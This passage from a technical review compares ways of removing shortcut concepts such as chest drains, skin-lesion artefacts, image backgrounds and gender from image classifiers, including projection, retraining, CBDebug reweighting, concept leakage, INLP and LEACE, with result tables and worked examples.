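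| Network predicts an affected class | 83.3% / 59.5% | 78.2% / 47.7% | 78.6% / 65.7% |
| SVM detects the artefact | 83.0% / 46.2% | 79.2% / 27.6% | 83.5% / 59.8% |
| Both | 83.0% / 50.3% | 79.2% / 27.4% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

Constant projection greatly reduced performance on clean images. EfficientNet-B0 had an accuracy of 51.5% and an F1 score of 8.5%, averaged equally over the eight diagnoses. A model that labeled every image a benign mole, the most common diagnosis in the dataset, would get the same scores and miss every melanoma.

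The reactive method worked better this time. Projecting when the network predicts an affected class raised accuracy on images with an added reflection by 9, 28 and 8 points in the three networks, and lowered it on clean images by 0, 1 and 7 points. The SVM was a weaker trigger. On VGG16, it had detected reflections in held-out data with 93.4% accuracy, but using it as the trigger raised accuracy on images with an added reflection only from 20.1% to 27.6%, compared with 56.8% for constant projection. This suggests that the SVM missed many of the added reflections.

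Bareeva and colleagues also report accuracy on test images in which the artefacts occurred naturally. With both conditions, it stayed at 80.4% in ResNet18, rose from 78.6% to 83.9% in VGG16 and fell from 83.9% to 58.9% in EfficientNet-B0. The percentages are consistent with only 56 such images, so the rise amounts to three images, but the fall is too large to attribute to chance. Some loss is expected when a network can no longer use a cue that usually led to the right answer. Bareeva and colleagues also warn that projection may alter valid concepts in the images that need correcting.

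### Results on four medical datasets

Pahde and colleagues (2025) tested both versions of projection on a wider range of medical data. For the images, they used the same artificial artefacts as in their search for shortcuts: the black circle in 20% of the training melanomas, the timestamp in 10% of the gut images that showed disease, and the extra brightness in 10% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart. Each cell gives accuracy on a clean test set, then on one where every image had the artefact.

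| Network and artefact | No correction | P-ClArC | Reactive P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, circle | 87% / 28% | 82% / 59% | 87% / 60% |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 97% / 62% | 83% / 92% | 97% / 92% |
| ResNet50, brightness | 81% / 44% | 72% / 76% | 81% / 76% |
| VGG16, circle | 85% / 25% | 42% / 58% | 84% / 59% |
| VGG16, timestamp | 97% / 67% | 78% / 88% | 97% / 89% |
| VGG16, brightness | 83% / 53% | 77% / 78% | 83% / 78% |
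| Vision transformer, circle | 81% / 27% | 81% / 30% | 81% / 30% |
| Vision transformer, timestamp | 93% / 42% | 93% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
| Vision transformer, brightness | 80% / 25% | 80% / 32% | 80% / 32% |

These are the best results so far for projection on the two convolutional networks. Projection recovered most of the accuracy lost to the timestamp and the brightness, and the reactive version did so while barely reducing accuracy on clean images. The brightness result is particularly useful because that artefact covers the whole image. The circle is a harder case. About half of the skin images show benign moles, so 60% is not far above the accuracy a model would get by labelling every image a benign mole. Fine-tuning ResNet50 with a penalty on using the direction did better than projection on all three artefacts.

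The fourth dataset consisted of heart recordings. The team added static to the first second of one channel in half of the training recordings from patients with a thickened left ventricle. When they added the static to every test recording, the uncorrected network wrongly reported this condition in 43% of the patients without it. Both versions of projection reduced this to 2% and left accuracy on clean recordings at 96%.

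All of these artefacts were artificial and easy to detect, which favours the reactive version. A faint drain behind a rib would be a harder test of the trigger. A separate measure of reliance on the concept is less reassuring than the accuracy figures. It takes the share of images for which a small step along the concept direction would raise the class score, and reports how far that share is from one half. The result is 0 if the steps have no consistent effect and 0.5 if they always move the score in the same direction. For brightness in ResNet50, projection raised accuracy on brightened images from 44% to 76% but lowered this measure only from 0.33 to 0.30. The remaining influence may still be small, because the measure ignores how much each step changes the score.

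In the vision transformer, projection barely helped with any of the three artefacts. An SVM could detect the brightening perfectly (AUC 1.0) from the transformer's last layer. Yet projection raised accuracy on brightened X-rays only from 25% to 32%, so the prediction must still have depended on brightness in ways that the projection did not remove.

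## Removing concepts before the classifier is trained, or retraining afterwards

Zeroing and projection keep the weights that the head learned while the shortcut was available. A head trained without the shortcut can put more weight on other concepts, including signs of disease to which the first head gave little weight. But the training data are just as biased as before, so the new head may also put more weight on another concept correlated with the shortcut.

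Suppose a head predicts pneumothorax from three concepts, each coded +1 when present and −1 when absent, and half of the training patients have the condition. A visible lung edge agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of patients, and a chest drain agrees with it in 95%. The leads of a heart monitor agree with the drain in 90% of patients and are otherwise unrelated to the disease, so they agree with the diagnosis in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of patients.

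If a cue is independent of the others and right in a share ρ of patients, logistic regression gives it a weight of ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)). This is 1.39 for the lung edge and 2.94 for the drain. The monitor leads get no weight, because they add no information once the drain is known. Zeroing the drain therefore leaves the head relying only on the lung edge. A new head trained without the drain instead gives the leads a weight of 1.82, so its prediction follows the leads whenever they conflict with the lung edge.

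| Head | Accuracy on patients like the training data | Accuracy when equipment is unrelated to disease |
|---|---|---|
| All three concepts | 95% | 50% |
| Drain zeroed, other weights unchanged | 80% | 80% |
| Trained again without the drain | 86% | 50% |

A developer who tested only on patients like those in the training data would prefer the retrained head, although it has only replaced one shortcut with another. The result depends on how often the leads agree with the drain. If they agreed in only 75% of patients, the leads' weight would be 0.97 and the new head would follow the lung edge. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also reports that models in general tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

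### What removal does to the other concepts

A model can replace a removed cue with one that is not a near-copy of it. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies linear models with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights fit the data perfectly in such models, and the paper assumes that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. For example, if there is a single training example in which one real sign and two spurious cues all equal 1 and the correct answer is 2, the smallest weights that fit are 2/3 on each. If we remove one cue and train again, the real sign and the other cue each get a weight of 1, so the prediction becomes more sensitive to the remaining cue. Khani and Liang saw the same effect in a network trained to detect lipstick in photographs of celebrities, where removing hair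 colour made the network less robust to earrings.

Khani and Liang's analysis also shows that removal can reduce accuracy even when the cue contains no information beyond the real signs. Suppose the correct answer is twice the first sign plus twice the second, but the only training example doesn't show the second. A model trained without the spurious cue gives the second sign a weight of zero. If the cue equals the first sign plus 1.5 times the second, a model that uses it gives the second sign an implicit weight of 1.5, much closer to the correct weight of 2. The same could happen with a sign of disease that few training patients show. In their experiments on real data, removing the cue lowered average accuracy, and the effect differed greatly between groups. Further training on unlabelled data brought average accuracy back to about its former level without restoring the dependence on the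 cue.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) describes how removing a cue can also harm a group when no weight shifts to the other cues. Alavi assumes that the cues are independent among patients with the same diagnosis, and removes a cue by randomising it in the training data, which drives its weight to zero. Suppose the lung edge has a weight of 2, the drain 2.5 and the monitor leads 1. A sick patient with a visible lung edge and monitor leads but no drain scores 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the head gets the diagnosis right. If a reviewer removes only the leads, the score falls to −0.5 and the head misses the patient, because the leads no longer help offset the missing drain.

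The head does worst on sick patients with neither a drain nor leads. Removing the leads raises their score from −1.5 to −0.5, which is still wrong. Alavi proves that in this model removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy in particular groups. Removing the drain instead of the leads would raise the lowest score to 2 − 1 = 1, and the head would be right for every group even with the leads still in place. The real signs only have to outweigh the remaining shortcuts combined, so a reviewer with little time should start with the strongest shortcut. Image classifiers in Alavi's experiments showed the predicted pattern. However, the independence assumption excludes cases where leads tend to accompany drains, and in those cases weight moves from one to the other.

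### ProtoMIL: seven features removed from a slide classifier

Sun and colleagues remove concepts before the final training of ProtoMIL, their classifier for microscope slides. A digitised slide is far too large for an image network to process whole, and its label usually indicates only whether the slide contains a tumour, not where. ProtoMIL therefore cuts the tissue into patches of 256 by 256 pixels, each 128 micrometres across. CONCH, an encoder that other researchers had trained on pathology images and text, computes the activations for every patch and stays frozen throughout.

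The team trained the sparse autoencoder on 7.7 million patches from two public collections. Camelyon16 has slides for detecting the spread of breast cancer, and PANDA has slides of prostate tissue. To interpret each of the 74 active features, the team picked the ten patches that activated it most strongly from a set of 10,000 normal and 10,000 tumour patches. A pathologist then described the feature from these ten patches, for instance as "epithelial tumor cells with rosette formation".

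The classifier works from the features alone. If hₚᵢ is the activation of concept i in patch p, and aₚ is the attention that the model gives the patch, the score for a class is

score = Σᵢ wᵢ (a₁h₁ᵢ + a₂h₂ᵢ + … + a_N h_Nᵢ) + bias

The attention values for a slide's N patches add up to one. Each concept's contribution is its weight times the attention-weighted sum in brackets. Averaging these contributions over a dataset shows which concepts the classifier uses most.

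The autoencoder needs no labels, so a reviewer can inspect its features before any classifier exists. The team reviewed all 74 features and found five artefacts: blue ink, yellow ink, pen marker, black pigment and blur. They also trained a first classifier on all the features and ranked their contributions on PANDA. Three of the ten largest contributions came from features without diagnostic content: blur and two features for the tissue border. The borders are not obvious artefacts, and the team needed a trained classifier to see that they mattered. The inks and the pigment were not in the top ten, but a rare artefact can have a small average contribution and still matter, because ink that appears on one slide in a hundred may decide the prediction for that slide.

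The two lists share the blur feature, so there are seven features in all. The team set them to zero in every patch and trained ProtoMIL again. The model could then learn new attention scores as well as new weights, which avoids the side effects of zeroing features in an attention model that is already trained.

| ProtoMIL | Camelyon16 accuracy | Camelyon16 AUC | PANDA accuracy | PANDA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
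| All features | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.970 |
| Trained again without the seven | 0.926 | 0.913 | 0.916 | 0.964 |

The rise in accuracy on Camelyon16 may be due to chance, because the official test set has only 129 slides. An accuracy of 0.907 means 117 correct slides, and a gain of 0.019 means two or three more. The standard error of an accuracy measured on so few slides is about 2.6 percentage points, which is more than the gain, and the AUC fell slightly. On PANDA, which has roughly 1,060 test slides, accuracy did not change and the AUC fell by 0.006. These results are good evidence that removing the seven features did little harm to performance on slides of the same kind.

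These results are not evidence that the classifier had depended on a shortcut or had stopped doing so. The test slides came from the same collections as the training slides, so any link between ink or blur and tumours probably held in both. Sun and colleagues did not test on slides where that link was broken, such as normal slides with added ink or tumour slides with added blur. They note that the seven features no longer contributed to the predictions, but this follows from fixing those features at zero. A pathologist agreed that the remaining concepts were more relevant to the diagnosis. But blur changes how every cell in a patch looks, so the other 67 features may respond to it too.

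Reviewers for the MICCAI medical-imaging conference raised similar points. One called it obvious that a network trained without some features would not base its predictions on them, and suggested using an external dataset. Another asked for a stress test with added artefacts. In their reply, Sun and colleagues listed tests on deliberately constructed shortcuts as future work.

### CBDebug: turning rejected concepts into weights for the images

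Retraining the head on the same data does nothing to stop it from relying on a substitute for the removed concept. CBDebug, which Enouen and Galhotra presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, therefore changes the data as well. A reviewer marks the unwanted concepts, and the method uses those concepts' activations to estimate which training images fit the shortcut and which break it, so nobody has to label the images for the shortcut.

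Let v be the activations of the rejected concepts in one image and y the image's class. CBDebug makes a second copy of all the pairs (v, y) and shuffles the classes in it, so that v and y become unrelated. It then trains a small classifier to tell shuffled pairs from real ones. If η is the probability that this classifier gives to "shuffled", the weight of image i is

uᵢ = η(yᵢ, vᵢ) / (1 − η(yᵢ, vᵢ))

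With an accurate classifier, this equals P(y)P(v) / P(y, v), the pair's expected frequency if the shortcut and the class were independent, divided by its actual frequency. This technique, called permutation weighting, works with continuous activations of many concepts at once, whereas Group DRO needs separate groups. Enouen and Galhotra average the weights over five shuffles and always score images that the small classifier was not trained on.

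We can illustrate the effect with the 1,000 invented chest X-rays from the discussion of worst-group accuracy, treating them as training data and the drain as the rejected concept.

| Patients | Images | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 80 | 0.16 | 12.5 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 20 | 4.38 | 87.5 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 45 | 2.50 | 112.5 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 855 | 0.92 | 787.5 |

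Before weighting, 80% of the sick patients and 5% of the healthy ones had a drain. After weighting, the share is 12.5% for both, so a drain no longer helps to predict the disease. However, the 20 X-rays of sick patients without a drain now count as much as almost 88, and training becomes unstable if such a group is very small. If the group is empty because the shortcut always occurs with the label, weighting cannot work, and Fel and colleagues instead penalised reliance on the concept during training.

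CBDebug also alters some images so that training depends less on small groups. To get the probability of altering each image, it subtracts the image's weight from the largest weight, scales the results to lie between 0 and 1, and raises them to a power, usually 2. Images that fit the shortcut have low weights, so the method alters them most often. With PIP-Net, the prototype model, it pastes in patches that strongly activate a rejected concept. With concepts named in words, it blends the image with a generated picture of the concept in a three-to-one ratio. For example, it might blend bamboo into a photo of a waterbird over water and keep the original label.

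This method suits Waterbirds, where the rejected concepts include both kinds of background. It should work less well for chest drains in X-rays. Pasting drains into X-rays of healthy patients weakens the link between drains and disease, but pasting a second drain into the X-ray of a patient who already has one does not, and the method cannot deliberately erase the first.

### Six reviewers and two kinds of bottleneck

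The reviewers, six graduate students in computer science, each marked spurious concepts in two kinds of model on two datasets, Waterbirds and MetaShift. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the shortcut is an indoor or outdoor setting. For PIP-Net, the reviewers saw the ten patches that most activated each prototype. For the post-hoc bottleneck, which scores named concepts with the image-and-text model CLIP, they saw a list of words. The instructions explained shortcut learning and told them that some words on the list were possibly spurious. The experiment therefore tests what one can do with reviewers' choices more than whether reviewers would notice a problem unprompted.

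The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. "Retrained" means ordinary further training after removal, on the original data.

| Version | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 | 71.9 | 84.5 | 52.4 |
| Concepts removed | 13.9 | 74.4 | 73.9 | 55.0 |
| Removed and retrained | 33.2 | 72.5 | 84.4 | 53.3 |
| Retrained with weights only | 55.6 | 74.2 | 87.3 | 56.1 |
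| Retrained with altered images only | 25.9 | 75.5 | 86.3 | 55.6 |
| CBDebug (both) | 51.9 | 79.4 | 89.3 | 57.3 |

Removal alone slightly improved PIP-Net's performance but hurt the post-hoc bottleneck model's. Enouen and Galhotra attribute the difference to the number of concepts in use, roughly 100 to 200 in PIP-Net and only 10 to 30 in the post-hoc model. A few backgrounds may contribute most of the score in a head with 20 concepts, and removing them leaves few bird features to classify with. A head with 150 prototypes loses a smaller share of its evidence when its backgrounds are removed.

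The explanation is plausible, but the models differ in other ways too. PIP-Net's encoder was trained on the task and could change during retraining, whereas in the post-hoc model CLIP stayed fixed and only the linear head was retrained. A misplaced cutoff may also account for some of the damage. The post-hoc model's average accuracy after removal had a standard deviation of 18.8 points across sessions, which would be expected if some edits pushed nearly all images into one class.

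CBDebug had the best worst-group accuracy in three of the four columns and raised average accuracy in all four, so there was no trade-off between the two. The size of the gain is uncertain. For the post-hoc model on Waterbirds, the standard deviation over the six sessions was 16.2 points, and weighting alone did as well as the full method. On PIP-Net, the standard deviation was 4.3 points, and the full method beat either of its two steps alone. The patches pasted in for PIP-Net came from real training photographs, which may be why they helped more than blended pictures.

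ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that penalises the encoder for responding to rejected patches, left PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy about unchanged on both datasets. Learning from Failure, which uses no reviewer and estimates which images break the shortcut from how training progresses, reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. By that comparison, the reviewers' choices added about four points on one dataset and about one on the other.

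The sessions also provide a rare measurement of reviewer agreement. Two students reviewed each trained model. For prototypes, their average agreement was 97.9% on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift. For named concepts, it was only 51.4% and 44.8%. Pictures of things like bamboo apparently left less room for interpretation than words on a list. CBDebug worked despite the disagreement, perhaps because the activations of any few background concepts are enough to distinguish images showing water from those showing land.

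### New backgrounds for old

Enouen and Galhotra listed the post-hoc model's five most important concepts for each class before and after retraining. The original model used "harbor" and "lake" as evidence for waterbirds, and "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. After the reviewers' removals and ordinary retraining, "water" entered the top five for waterbirds and "bamboo" entered the top five for landbirds. The theory predicts such substitutes. They were probably weaker shortcuts than the originals, since worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 33.2%, but the model still did worse than guessing on its worst group.

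The replacements were available because a sparse head gives most of the concepts in its bank a weight of zero, and the students reviewed only the concepts in use. The full bank for Waterbirds had several hundred entries, including "river", "sand" and "water", which nobody had rejected because the first model did not use them. A reviewer could mark the whole bank in advance, or review the model again after each round of retraining until no new background concepts appear. Either would take more time, and a concept whose name seems unrelated to the background could still convey it.

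After CBDebug, the top five concepts for waterbirds were all bird features, such as "duck-like body" and "orange wings". The lists for other tasks were less convincing. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model had to tell blond hair from dark hair, and gender was the shortcut. The original model had used "male face" as evidence of dark hair. CBDebug replaced it with "dark color", but also with "granite", "mirror" and "house". Either these were new background shortcuts, or the activations measured something other than the concepts they were named for.

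### A language model's choices, and the results on skin lesions

Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, a now outdated language model. They gave it only a description of the task and the name of a concept, without images or information about how the classifier used the concept, and asked whether the concept was spurious. Using a language model made it easy to add CelebA and ISIC, the collection of skin images. They tested ISIC for seven artefacts, including rulers, ink, gel bubbles and dark corners. These would give 128 combinations, too many to score separately, so they report the AUC on ISIC.

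| Version of the post-hoc model | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | ISIC, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 76.2% | 8.7% | 0.393 |
| Concepts removed | 2.5% | 19.9% | 6.5% | 0.417 |
| Removed and retrained | 38.0% | 79.9% | 22.2% | 0.377 |
| Retrained with weights only | 61.9% | 73.9% | 53.3% | 0.526 |
| Retrained with altered images only | 32.9% | 71.5% | 38.9% | 0.186 |
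| CBDebug (both) | 58.3% | 68.7% | 51.3% | 0.580 |

The language model removed more concepts than the students did. Without retraining, its choices left worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 2.5%, compared with 13.9% for the students' choices, but did less damage on MetaShift, where the figures were 79.6% and 73.9%. On CelebA, average accuracy fell to 19.9%. Reversing this two-way classifier's answers would make it right about 80% of the time, so lost information alone doesn't explain the drop. Removal probably shifted the classifier's cutoff, and ordinary retraining brought the average back to 79.9%.

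The trade-off in correction is clearest on CelebA, where CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by 42.6 points but lowered average accuracy by 7.5 points. Weighting without altered images did better on both measures, with a worst-group accuracy of 53.3% and a drop of 2.3 points in average accuracy. With either method, worst-group accuracy was only just above 50%, which is chance level for a question with two answers.

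The ISIC result is the only medical one, and it is weak. The original AUC of 0.393 means that the model ranked benign lesions above malignant ones more often than not, on test images chosen to expose reliance on artefacts. Removal barely improved the AUC, which a misplaced cutoff cannot explain, so the remaining concepts evidently still gave a misleading ranking. CBDebug raised the AUC to 0.580, with a standard deviation of 0.116 over three training runs. That is too low for a usable diagnostic model and not clearly different from guessing.

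Altering images without weighting them reduced the AUC to 0.186. Enouen and Galhotra had already worried that blending generated pictures into medical images would make them unrealistic, and had altered fewer images when combining the method with weighting. The bank also had only eight diagnostic concepts for skin lesions, such as "blue-white veil" and "irregular streaks", alongside a larger set of textures. With so few legitimate concepts to use instead, even a well-corrected head may do poorly. Enouen and Galhotra add that their method rejects a concept for all classes at once, so it cannot handle one that is spurious for a single class.

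### Gender returning through other concepts

In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) found that retraining undid the removal of concepts. They trained a concept bottleneck model to recognise 200 activities, such as frying and pedalling, in 20,792 photographs of people. GPT-3 proposed the 1,976 concepts, and CLIP scored how well each one matched an image. Men and women were about equally common overall, but within an activity the more common gender made up 61.5% of the images on average.

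The team wanted predictions that did not exaggerate this imbalance. They measured how well one can guess a person's gender from the predicted activity, then subtracted how well one can guess it from the true activity labels with enough random errors added to match the model's accuracy. This difference, called bias amplification, is zero for a model whose mistakes are unrelated to gender. The bottleneck scored 8.19 points at an accuracy of 41.5%, hardly better than the 8.68 points of a network trained directly on CLIP's activations.

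Tong and colleagues looked for gendered concepts in two ways. A language model rated the concepts' names, which yielded 46 concepts to remove. They also trained the bottleneck to predict gender and took the 50 concepts with the largest weights. Some of these were expected, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse". Others were "clay", "a mat" and "a goal", which suggests that gender was spread across concepts whose names are unrelated to it.

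When they removed the rated concepts and retrained the head, bias amplification did not improve. They suggest that the new head picked up gender from a different combination of the remaining activations. They then went back to the original head and zeroed the concepts only at test time. This lowered bias amplification by 0.3 points for the 46 rated concepts and by 0.5 points for the 50 chosen with gender labels, while accuracy fell by about 0.6%. The improvement is evidence against retraining only if such small differences are reliable, and they give no error margins, though they averaged each measurement over five runs.

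Many weak concepts can together change a prediction. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, a photograph of frying, 332 concepts made a nonzero contribution. The largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove", but the 307 smallest added up to about as much as the top eight, and leaving out those 307 changed the prediction to "cooking". They therefore tried keeping only the strongest activations in each image and setting the rest to zero, which reduced bias amplification to 7.84 points and raised accuracy to 43.4%.

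Adversarial debiasing gave the largest reduction in bias amplification. A second network learns to predict gender from the classifier's output, and the head learns to classify well while making gender hard to predict. Combined with the filter on activations, this lowered bias amplification to 6.29 points at an accuracy of 42.7%. Adversarial debiasing needs gender labels for the training images, while removing a list of rejected concepts does not. If those labels exist, Tong and colleagues advise against removing concepts at all.

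### Whether the two findings conflict

CBDebug improved models by retraining them, but Tong and colleagues found that retraining cancelled the benefit of removal. Most of the apparent disagreement arises because "retraining" refers to two different procedures. Tong and colleagues retrained on unchanged data, as in the "removed and retrained" rows of Enouen and Galhotra's results. Those rows also show substitution, and for PIP-Net they are slightly worse than removal alone. CBDebug, by contrast, weakens the correlation in the data before the head learns from them, which Tong and colleagues did not try.

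The post-hoc bottleneck on Waterbirds still differs, since even ordinary retraining beat removal there by 33.2% to 13.9%. The number of concepts may explain this. The students rejected some of the 10 to 30 concepts in use, including several of the most important, which damaged the old head so badly that almost any refitting would have helped. Tong and colleagues rejected 46 of 1,976 concepts, or 2.3%, so their old head lost little accuracy and had little to gain from retraining, while the other 1,930 concepts could still convey gender to a new head. PIP-Net is between the two in size, and its results for removal and ordinary retraining were within two points of each other on both datasets. The three models differ in too many respects to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the invented example with the monitor leads, in which the benefit of retraining depends on what the remaining concepts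 can reveal about the removed one.

In the SHIFT experiments, too, retraining on biased biographies was safe after an edit removed nearly all the gender information, but it hardly helped when an incomplete dictionary left much of that information in place.

The studies also use different measures, worst-group accuracy and bias amplification, and neither reports both. Worst-group accuracy rises when a head gets better at the task for any reason, so part of an improvement after retraining may come from a better cutoff or better use of bird features. Bias amplification measures only how much information about gender a model's predictions carry, compared with those of another model of equal accuracy. A retrained head could improve on the first measure without improving on the second.

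Weighting also might not have solved the problem with gender. The weights make the class independent of the rejected concepts' activations, but 46 activations may describe gender much less completely than a few backgrounds describe water and land. Khani and Liang prove that balancing a spurious cue against the label is not enough to ensure that removing the cue will reduce the error.

Before deciding whether to retrain, a developer can check for substitutes by fitting a classifier that predicts the rejected concept from the accepted ones. The patients should preferably share a diagnosis, so that the classifier can't rely on signs of the disease. If it does much better than chance, training a new head on the same biased data is risky. For ProtoMIL, the developer would test whether a classifier could still distinguish blurred slides from sharp ones using the 67 remaining features.

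## How a removed concept survives, and penalising its use instead

A model can keep using a concept after a reviewer has zeroed it, projected it out or retrained the head without it. Retraining may make the model rely on another cue, such as monitor leads instead of a drain, but the original concept can also survive. It may remain in the scores of concepts the reviewer kept, return along a new direction, or persist in a pattern that no linear classifier can detect. Some researchers therefore leave the concept in the activations and train the model not to depend on it.

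### Leakage through the remaining concepts

In most concept bottleneck models, a concept score is a probability, and its exact value can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so a head that received only yes-or-no values could not distinguish them. But if the encoder scores cats slightly higher for fur than for tail, and dogs the other way round, the head can distinguish them by comparing the two scores.

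Training the encoder and head together encourages this, because a small distortion of a concept score incurs little penalty and can make the label much easier to predict. The table gives results for 200 bird species and 112 concepts. "Soft" models pass probabilities to the head, and "hard" models pass only zeros and ones. The middle column counts a bird as correct only if the model gets all of that bird's concepts right.

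| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, encoder and head trained separately | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, trained together, concept weight 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, trained together, concept weight 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each concept predicted from the earlier ones too | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With a concept weight of 0.01, the model got every concept right for only one bird in a thousand, yet it named the species correctly for 82.1%. Its scores must have encoded the species in a way that had little to do with the names of the concepts. When Havasi and colleagues replaced the scores of jointly trained models with the true concept values, accuracy fell because the correction also removed the hidden information. The soft and hard models are not exactly comparable because the hard ones had a more flexible head.

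Leakage can occur without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five, using images that contained neither. They then trained a second network to classify digits as odd or even from those two scores alone. Since both concepts were false for every image, accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between, say, "four" and "not four", so it gives the second network information about the image even when the concept is absent.

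Another of their experiments resembles leaving the drain off the list of concepts. The label was positive if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the bottleneck had named concepts for only two of them. A network given the true yes-or-no values of those two had an AUC of 0.875, while the jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Training had put the omitted concept into the scores for the other two, each of which predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75. Forcing concept representations to be uncorrelated did not stop the leakage, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

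Rounding every score to zero or one removes most, but not all, of the room for hidden information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the digits. Havasi and colleagues also add unnamed concepts, which the model learns itself, to cover whatever the list lacks. This helps when the list omits real evidence, but if it omits a shortcut, the model may well learn to encode that shortcut in the unnamed concepts. A developer can at least leave the unnamed concepts out of the final prediction.

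Leakage is hard to notice because it does not lower accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. The paper proposes a test that uses two linear classifiers to predict the label from the concepts least correlated with it. One classifier uses the true values of these concepts, and the other uses the model's scores for them. If the second classifier is more accurate, the extra accuracy comes from leakage. The test requires true concept labels, which many models with automatically generated concepts lack.

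### INLP and the features it can delete

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is meant to remove a concept from the activations more thoroughly than a single projection can. It trains a linear probe to detect the concept and projects out the direction the probe uses, then repeats both steps on the resulting activations for several rounds.

As we saw, a probe's direction can tilt away from the true effect of a drain to cancel out differences in exposure. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it can also tilt towards the features needed for the task, even when the concept's own features are enough to identify the concept perfectly. Their proof concerns probes that leave the widest possible gap between examples with and without the concept. If the task features agree with the concept in the examples nearest the boundary,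 giving those features some weight widens the gap.

Suppose each person's activations are (m, g), where m is evidence about profession and g represents gender. A fair head predicts profession using only the sign of the first activation. The right direction to remove is (0, 1), but profession and gender are correlated, so the probe learns (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out this direction changes the first activation from m to 0.64m − 0.48g. Two people with m = 0.5 had the same score before the projection, but afterwards the one with g = 1 scores −0.16 and the one with g = −1 scores 0.80. The head now assigns them different professions because of their gender, which did not affect its predictions before.

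A second round would make things worse, because only one direction remains after the first projection and removing it leaves nothing. Activations with hundreds of dimensions take more rounds to destroy, but Kumar and colleagues prove that repeated projection can delete all the information in them.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem on four datasets, one synthetic and three text. As the correlation between task and concept grew, INLP removed more of the task features, until the classifier did no better than chance. When they started with a classifier that did not use the concept, INLP either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy. A drop in accuracy after removal is therefore poor evidence that the model relied on the concept. They also show that adversarial training, in which the model is trained so that a probe cannot detect the concept, can leave much of the concept in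 place.

### What LEACE guarantees

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) avoids the tilted probe by working directly from averages. *LEACE* (2023) proves that the average activation is the same with and without the concept if and only if no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess under any convex loss, including cross-entropy. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by mean squared change.

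For a yes-or-no concept, let δ be the difference between the two averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, which we assume can be inverted. The general formula then reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction is a linear classifier's estimate of how much more of the concept is in x than in the average input. LEACE subtracts that amount along δ. Fel and colleagues observe that LEACE uses the classifier's direction to measure the concept and the difference of means to remove it.

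In the exposure example, where the activations were (d + e, e) for drain d and exposure e, projecting out the correct direction also removed exposure from the first neuron. LEACE gives (e + d̄, e), where d̄ is the average of d. The first neuron no longer responds to the drain, and both neurons still respond to exposure.

The guarantee applies to the data used to fit the averages, so those data must include cases where the concept and the label differ. If every sick patient has a drain and no healthy patient does, making the average activations equal for patients with and without drains also makes them equal for sick and healthy patients. LEACE would then remove everything a linear head could use for the diagnosis. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label, but SPLINCE cannot help either when the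 concept and the label always coincide.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still help rank patients by a concept when both groups have the same average score. Suppose every patient without a drain scores 0, while among those with a drain, 90% score 1 and 10% score −9. Both groups average 0, but a patient with a drain outranks one without in 90% of pairs, for an AUC of 0.9. LEACE's guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE removes at most one direction, and any other differences between the groups remain.

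### A background that returned within two layers

Fel and colleagues tested these methods on their version of Waterbirds, where every training bird matches its background. To find the background direction, they placed each of 64 birds on both land and water and ran the 128 images through DINOv2. They subtracted each bird's land activations from its water activations, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length one. Because each pair of images shows the same bird, the subtraction largely cancels it, and the team did not need to know its class. The test set contained 256 other birds, each on both backgrounds.

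When the encoder was frozen and only the head was trained, projection, INLP and LEACE all brought worst-group accuracy close to that of training on balanced data. Removal worked less well when the team applied it at block 9, inside the network, and let every layer change. After LEACE, the original background direction had an AUC of 0.44 for telling water from land, and a newly fitted linear probe reached 0.59, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But a nonlinear probe at the same block had an AUC above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

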